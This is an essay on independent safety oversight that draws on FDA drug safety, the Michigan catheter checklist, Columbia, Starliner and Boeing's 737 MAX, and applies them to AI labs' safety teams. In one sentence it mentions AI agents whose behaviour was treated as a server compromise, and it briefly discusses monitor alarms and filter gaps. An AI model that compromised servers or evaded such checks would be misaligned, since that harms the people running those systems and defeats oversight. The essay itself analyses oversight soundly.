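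GAO's recommendations were fairly modest. It wanted the FDA to track safety problems, improve its dispute procedures and clarify when safety staff could address advisory committees. It did not recommend giving safety staff the final decision. It warned that its four cases could not represent every drug, and it did not judge who had been right about the science.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, went further in *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006). It recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval, which is close to Abbott's divided settlement. It also recommended putting a member of the safety staff on the team reviewing each new drug.

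In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies and label changes after approval. Before that, the agency mostly had to negotiate with companies, which had completed only about a quarter of the studies they agreed to do. The law gave the FDA more power over companies but did not create the independent safety centre that Psaty wanted. The agency later promised its safety office an equal voice. Government auditors found in 2009 that this change was unfinished, and in 2015 that the FDA's records of safety problems were still too unreliable for systematic oversight. Because no such centre was ever set up, the FDA's history shows much more about the weaknesses of advice than about what a veto would have done.

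### Stopping a doctor in intensive care

The Keystone project in Michigan did give staff the power to stop the insertion of central venous catheters, tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria that get in through a catheter can cause a fatal bloodstream infection. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units, with up to 28,000 deaths.

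The project promoted five precautions: washing hands, covering the patient and doctor with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Units used a checklist, and staff stopped colleagues who weren't following the precautions, except in an emergency. The published study doesn't specify which staff did this, but it was the nurses' job in an earlier project at Johns Hopkins Hospital that Keystone built on.

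Of the 108 units that joined, 103 reported results. Pronovost and colleagues counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days. A catheter-day is one day that one patient has a catheter.

| | Before | First 3 months after | 16 to 18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units reporting | 55 | 96 | 70 |
| Median infection rate | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean infection rate | 7.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

A median of zero means at least half the units had no infections in that period. Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni (2010), in *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, found that the lower rates persisted for another 18 months.

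The original study had no control group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the project. The researchers found a similar fall when they looked only at units with complete data, so the missing figures probably don't explain the result. More importantly, they did not measure how often staff followed the precautions or stopped a colleague, so they could not separate the effect of stopping from everything else the project changed.

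As part of the project, units created carts holding all the necessary supplies, set daily goals for patients and received regular reports of their infection rates. The project also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 19 percent of the hospitals had it in their catheter kits, and six weeks after the letter 64 percent had it in their supply carts. A nurse's authority to insist on chlorhexidine would have made little difference in a hospital that had none.

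### The English attempt to copy it

England tried a similar programme, *Matching Michigan*, in more than 200 intensive care units between 2009 and 2011. The infection rate in adult units fell to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan's final average. But *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) points out that units joined in stages, and those still waiting improved just as fast as those already taking part. Infections acquired outside intensive care also fell at the same rate.

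This doesn't show that the precautions failed, because the government had been promoting nearly the same ones since 2007 and English hospitals may already have been benefiting. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. One of the 17 transformed its practices, five strengthened work they had already begun, and 11 changed little. Many staff saw the programme as another order from the government. One of the researchers had helped lead the programme, so he had some reason to blame the circumstances instead of the design.

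Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe the checklist as only one part of the explanation for Michigan's results. They report that staff from different units met regularly, came to see infections as a problem they could solve together, and did not want to fall behind their peers. Infection figures kept staff under pressure, and the organisers relied mostly on persuasion, with an occasional threat. Later studies with control groups, including a randomised trial outside Michigan, suggest that the programme probably worked, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from letting staff stop doctors.

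Observations from the same English units show why permission to object may not be enough. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* (Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) describes a nurse who offered a sterile gown to a senior doctor during a catheter insertion. He refused it, and she left it on the edge of the trolley in case he changed his mind. She knew the rule but lacked the standing to enforce it. A more senior nurse in another unit had that standing, and had openly ordered surgeons not to touch a patient until they had washed their hands.

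Staff in Michigan had more support. A physician and a nurse led each team, which also included a senior manager, according to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*. A nurse who stopped a doctor could therefore expect another doctor and a senior manager to take her side.

### A checklist and a judgment

A nurse who sees a doctor pick up a catheter with unwashed hands knows the doctor has broken a rule, and the doctor usually agrees with the rule. She doesn't have to predict whether this patient will get an infection. If she is mistaken, the doctor loses a few minutes. Graham had to estimate from incomplete records how many heart attacks a drug was causing, using methods that well-qualified colleagues distrusted. If he had been wrong and the FDA had followed his advice, patients might have lost a useful drug.

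Even within Keystone, the organisers treated judgments differently from precautions that anyone present could check. Staff could stop a colleague over such a precaution, but they discussed whether a patient still needed a catheter at their daily rounds, because that depends on what the medical team expects to do next.

AI labs face both kinds of decision.

| Decision | What somebody must establish | Closer to |
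|---|---|---|
| Start a test in which agents should have no internet access | Whether the connection is closed | The catheter checklist |
| Give contractors a model that should have bioweapon filters | Whether the filters are on | The catheter checklist |
| Release a model that needs a safety report | Whether the report is complete | The catheter checklist |
| Continue after a monitor raises an alarm | Whether the alarm is false | Between the two |
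| Declare that a model has reached a Critical threshold | What ambiguous tests imply about real attacks | Vioxx |
| Accept the safeguards on a finished model | How much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it | Vioxx |

A lab could safely let many people stop work over the first three. An employee with a checklist could have caught the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters without knowing any biology. OpenAI's 30-minute rule begins like a checklist, with an alarm and a deadline, but staff must then judge whether the alarm is false.

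A lab's checklist would probably be less reliable than Keystone's. Doctors had good evidence that each of the five precautions prevented infections, and hospitals could count the infections that still occurred. Labs have less evidence about which precautions prevent a rare disaster, and they can't measure success by counting disasters. An employee may confirm every item and still miss a danger that nobody thought to list.

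In cases like Vioxx, the FDA's experience supports giving safety specialists more than an advisory role but less than a permanent veto. If the safety office had had the power, it could have suspended the high dose after VIGOR while researchers studied the lower ones. Graham estimated that the high dose made up only 15 to 20 percent of use, so most patients would have kept their treatment. A lab's safety team could have a similar power to withhold a new model from outside customers for a few weeks while the team finished its tests. To end the delay early, an executive would have to hear from the specialist who had raised the concern and give reasons in writing.

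## Do independent engineers stay independent? Evidence from NASA and Boeing

A safety team's power to delay a release does little good if its members are afraid to use it. The company pays them, promotes them and controls what information they see. NASA and Boeing both relied on engineers who were supposed to resist their own organisations, and investigators later examined how those engineers behaved under pressure.

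### The photographs nobody took of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 81 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members. During the flight, engineers had asked three times for military images of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened to each request.

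The group that reviews launch film noticed the strike the next day but had no clear view of the damage. Its chair, Bob Page, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale for images. Five days later Hale called a military representative who did not handle such requests. He did so without asking Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team. Bob White, a manager at the main shuttle contractor, had passed on his employees' concerns to Lambert Austin at NASA. Austin phoned a different military office but described the call as gathering information.

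The third request came from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, who had no clear place in the mission's chain of command. They all wanted images, and on 21 January their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed his engineering department to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Because he had not used the mission's channel, managers thought the engineers would like the images but the flight didn't need them.

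The next morning Ham tried to find out who had a "requirement" for images. She asked several managers, who said they had none, but not the team analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known the team wanted images. "We were all trying to do the right thing," she said at a press conference, according to Aerospace America.

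The team then learned that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators asked what that meant, most of the engineers shrugged. The engineers needed images to find out how bad the damage was, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before seeking any. The burden of proof had moved to the worried engineers, as it had before the Challenger launch. Rocha drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and recalling NASA's safety posters, which told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

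A veto might not have saved Columbia, because the engineers' own analysis was wrong. They estimated the damage with software that NASA had tested on pieces of debris up to three cubic inches, but the foam was about 400 times as large. The software predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this result because the software usually overestimated damage. On 24 January they reported that they had found no threat to the flight, while stressing how uncertain they were. The summary that reached Ham's team mentioned the uncertainty only briefly.

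Ham also thought that nobody could do anything about serious damage. A later NASA study for the investigators found that another shuttle, Atlantis, could perhaps have rescued the crew, though with great difficulty. Managers doubted that the images would be sharp enough, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how sharp they would be.

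### Safety staff paid by the programme they checked

NASA's separate safety staff attended the meetings but were largely silent. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's most senior safety official, deferred to the shuttle's managers when a colleague raised the question of images. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the investigators found that this was not true in practice.

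They put much of the blame on how NASA organised and paid for safety. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so it funded the people who were supposed to oversee it. One official at the Johnson Space Center held safety posts for both the centre and the programme, and had to independently assess his own activities. Congress's auditors had criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA had not changed it.

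The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority. It would set technical standards, have the sole right to grant exceptions to them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. In Abbott's terms, it would have full jurisdiction over diagnosis. It would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so the managers it obstructed could not withhold its funding.

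### How NASA changed the remedy

Sean O'Keefe, then head of NASA, called this one of the investigators' most difficult organisational recommendations, SpaceNews reported when he appointed a retired admiral to help carry it out. In the first version, NASA's chief engineer gave senior experts personal "warrants" over a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or over an engineering discipline. These experts had the same authority as project managers on human safety, and they were paid from a separate pool.

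By 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, was moving this authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. The engineers who now hold it often work alongside a project's team every day, so they learn of problems earlier than a distant expert would. They may also come to see those problems as the team does.

*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes the system at NASA's Goddard centre, where the engineering and safety chains of command run parallel to project management and have separate funding. Any employee, however junior, may file a formal dissent against a decision. The two sides write down exactly where they disagree and what each thinks the risks are, and then someone in authority decides. A dissenter who loses can appeal to higher levels, up to the administrator. NASA forbids retribution, and whoever holds the technical authority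 must help the dissenter through the process.

This procedure would have let Rocha appeal without feeling that he was breaking the chain of command. But it calls for "a well-supported argument", and he lacked the photographs that would have supported his. He would have done better to dissent from the refusal to take them, which was much easier to challenge than the conclusion that the wing was safe.

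NASA has kept funding for its independent engineers separate from project budgets, and left that funding unchanged in a decision memo after a review (NASA, 2018). According to a NASA presentation, a project's lead safety officer can support the technical authority while on the project's payroll but cannot hold that authority.

How well formal dissent works is harder to judge. Hyde and colleagues each presented a dissent from their own experience, including one about the XRISM space telescope. Engineers do use the procedure, then, but three examples are too few to show how often they win. Dissenters also can't appeal beyond the administrator. Jack Daleo reported that in July 2025 more than 280 current and former employees sent NASA's interim head a letter of "formal dissent" from changes dictated by the White House. They were appealing to an official appointed by the president whose policies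 they opposed.

### Starliner's empty return

In the summer of 2024, NASA faced a decision like the one it had faced with Columbia. Boeing's Starliner capsule had taken the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed test, but it lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached. The visit was meant to last one to two weeks, and NASA extended it while engineers ran thruster tests on the ground. Boeing was confident that the capsule could bring the crew home, but NASA was not, and it flew Starliner back empty in September. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

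In 2003 NASA had treated uncertainty about the damage as a reason to carry on, but this time uncertainty was enough for it to keep the crew off the spacecraft. Another propulsion failure on the way down left some of the capsule's thrusters without full backup during re-entry (NASASpaceflight, 2026). The capsule still landed safely, so the crew might well have survived, but NASA had avoided a risk it did not understand.

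It is much less clear that the technical authority deserves the credit. NASA had a second spacecraft available, which made caution far easier than it would have been for Columbia. Its leaders also spoke openly about the two lost shuttles, and people around the world were following the decision.

NASA's investigation report, published in February 2026, describes an unhealthy argument behind the cautious decision. Leaders of NASA's crew programme and Boeing "consistently conveyed a position of risk acceptance and readiness to undock" (quoted in Roberto, 2026), which many colleagues thought premature. The journalist Joey Roulette reported yelling matches over how to bring the crew home. The investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as faulty hardware, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Scientific American noted that staff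 outside the programme and Boeing felt particularly excluded.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged that the agency had let its desire to have two companies that could carry astronauts influence engineering decisions. He also blamed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts, according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

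NASA did not formally classify the Starliner flight as a mishap until the report came out, more than 20 months after the thrusters failed. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* explains that an earlier declaration would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. A member of the panel said that without one, it was unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who could decide. OpenAI's responders made a similar choice in July 2026 when they classified their agents' behaviour as a server compromise, and in both cases the classification determined which specialists took charge.

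### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify new aircraft but has too few specialists to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. It used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing ran its own FAA-authorised unit, chose the members and supervised them through company managers. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially left 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 plans.

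The MAX included new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that FAA representatives inside Boeing had known important facts and not passed them on. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system. One of the FAA's representatives agreed to this.

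In 2016 Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid extra training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

In an internal survey that year, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29 percent feared consequences if they complained about it. Not every mistake came from pressure. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds, as FAA guidance allowed. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the government's own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over protection for the MAX's rudder cables.

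Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new representative, and representatives may talk to the agency directly. Managers who interfere with them face fines. The law also set up an expert panel, which interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. By then, Boeing had put its representatives under separate management, and the panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first, and many employees doubted they could report problems safely.

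The panel's concern proved justified. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included pressuring a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards, and Congress had banned such interference roughly three or more years before the incident. The FAA had renewed Boeing's authority for three years that May, and in the autumn it still let the company resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft.

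### Where independence is won or lost

| | NASA's technical authorities | Boeing's representatives during MAX certification | Boeing's representatives since the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Delegated from the administrator through engineering and safety managers | Boeing selected them | Boeing selects them, and the FAA approves each new one |
| Pay | Separate from the project's budget | Boeing | Boeing |
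| Career | Depends on engineering or safety managers | Depended on Boeing managers | Depends on a separate part of Boeing, with some room for retaliation |
| Information | Close to the project | Close to the project, but did not always share what they knew | Close to the project, with a protected right to tell the FAA |
| Appeal | Up to the administrator | Mainly within Boeing | Directly to the FAA |

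Boeing's representatives were better informed than the FAA's own staff, but Boeing could punish them for sharing what they knew. NASA's engineers have more protection for their pay and careers, but their appeals stay inside the agency, so they depend on an administrator who is willing to disrupt a programme. Boeing's representatives can now take concerns outside the company, although they still work for it.

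### Why workers don't stop the job

Oil companies commonly give everyone on a site the authority to stop unsafe work, and US rules have required this offshore since 2013. Workers often don't use this authority. In a 2011 survey by Ragain and colleagues, more than 2,600 employees, many of them in oil and gas, said they intervened in only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. Many expected the other person to become defensive or angry, or thought speaking up would make no difference. The researchers worked for a safety consultancy that sells training on this problem, but accident investigators have found the same reluctance.

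On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, a test gave a pressure reading that should have warned the crew that oil and gas could enter the well. They talked themselves into a harmless explanation and continued. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. Everyone aboard had the right to stop the job, but in a survey of workers for the rig's owner a few weeks earlier, only about half had felt able to report a risky situation without reprisal, according to *The New York Times*.

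Two years later a pipe began leaking at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Workers tried to find and repair the leak while the unit was still running, and the pipe ruptured. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 of them. Eighteen escaped before the vapour caught fire, and the other, a firefighter inside a fire engine, was caught in the fireball but got out. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, said stop-work authority can fail because workers may think that someone more senior should decide, may not want to delay the job, or may fear reprisal.

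Fear is therefore only part of the explanation. The Deepwater Horizon crew had persuaded themselves that the reading was harmless, so a promise not to punish anyone would not have helped them. A rule requiring them to stop after any unexplained reading might have helped, because it would have applied whether or not they felt alarmed.

### How much of this applies to AI labs?

Safety staff at AI labs have less independence in pay, careers and appointment than NASA's technical authorities, and about as much as Boeing's representatives had during the MAX's certification. The company pays their salaries and often gives them shares, and OpenAI's leadership appoints the committee that advises it on releases. A lab could copy much of NASA's system without any scientific advance by giving safety staff a budget and a manager outside product development, and by letting testers appeal to the board.

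Other parts would be harder to transfer. Aerospace engineers have recognised training and detailed technical standards, so an engineer who objects to a design can point to the requirement it fails to meet. An AI tester may have to argue about whether the test measures anything important. A formal dissent procedure that demands a well-supported argument would therefore favour whoever controls the tests. Aircraft failures are also easier to recognise, and investigators usually publish the cause. If a model quietly makes thousands of people more dependent on it, the company and its critics may never agree that anything failed.

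Regulators give aerospace engineers a further advantage. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and can withdraw Boeing's authority to certify aircraft. The evaluators now embedded in AI labs are there with the companies' consent and can't stop a release.

Labs also work faster, so an appeal through several layers of management might outlast the training run it concerns. This problem is not unique to AI, though, since NASA had only 16 days to act on Columbia. A lab could keep the disputed work on hold until the appeal ends and give each level of management a few days to decide. The tester would then not lose merely because executives were busy, and a mistaken objection would delay the work only for a limited time.

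AI researchers who fall out with one lab can often find a job at another, while Boeing's engineers had few other places to build airliners. The threat of dismissal should therefore frighten AI researchers less. But a researcher who leaves loses access to the model and the evidence, and unvested shares are a reason to stay quiet.

Boeing's representatives faced undue pressure even though they had professional training, written standards and a regulator that could ground the company's aircraft. AI labs lack most of those supports, so there is little reason to expect their safety staff to resist pressure any better just because they have a formal right to object.

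The Columbia investigators made another recommendation that labs could adopt more easily. They wanted the military to photograph every shuttle in orbit as a standard requirement, so that engineers would no longer have to prove they needed images. Under that rule, Rocha's team would have had its photographs without asking. A lab could likewise give its testers routine access to training records, monitoring logs and unfiltered versions of each model.
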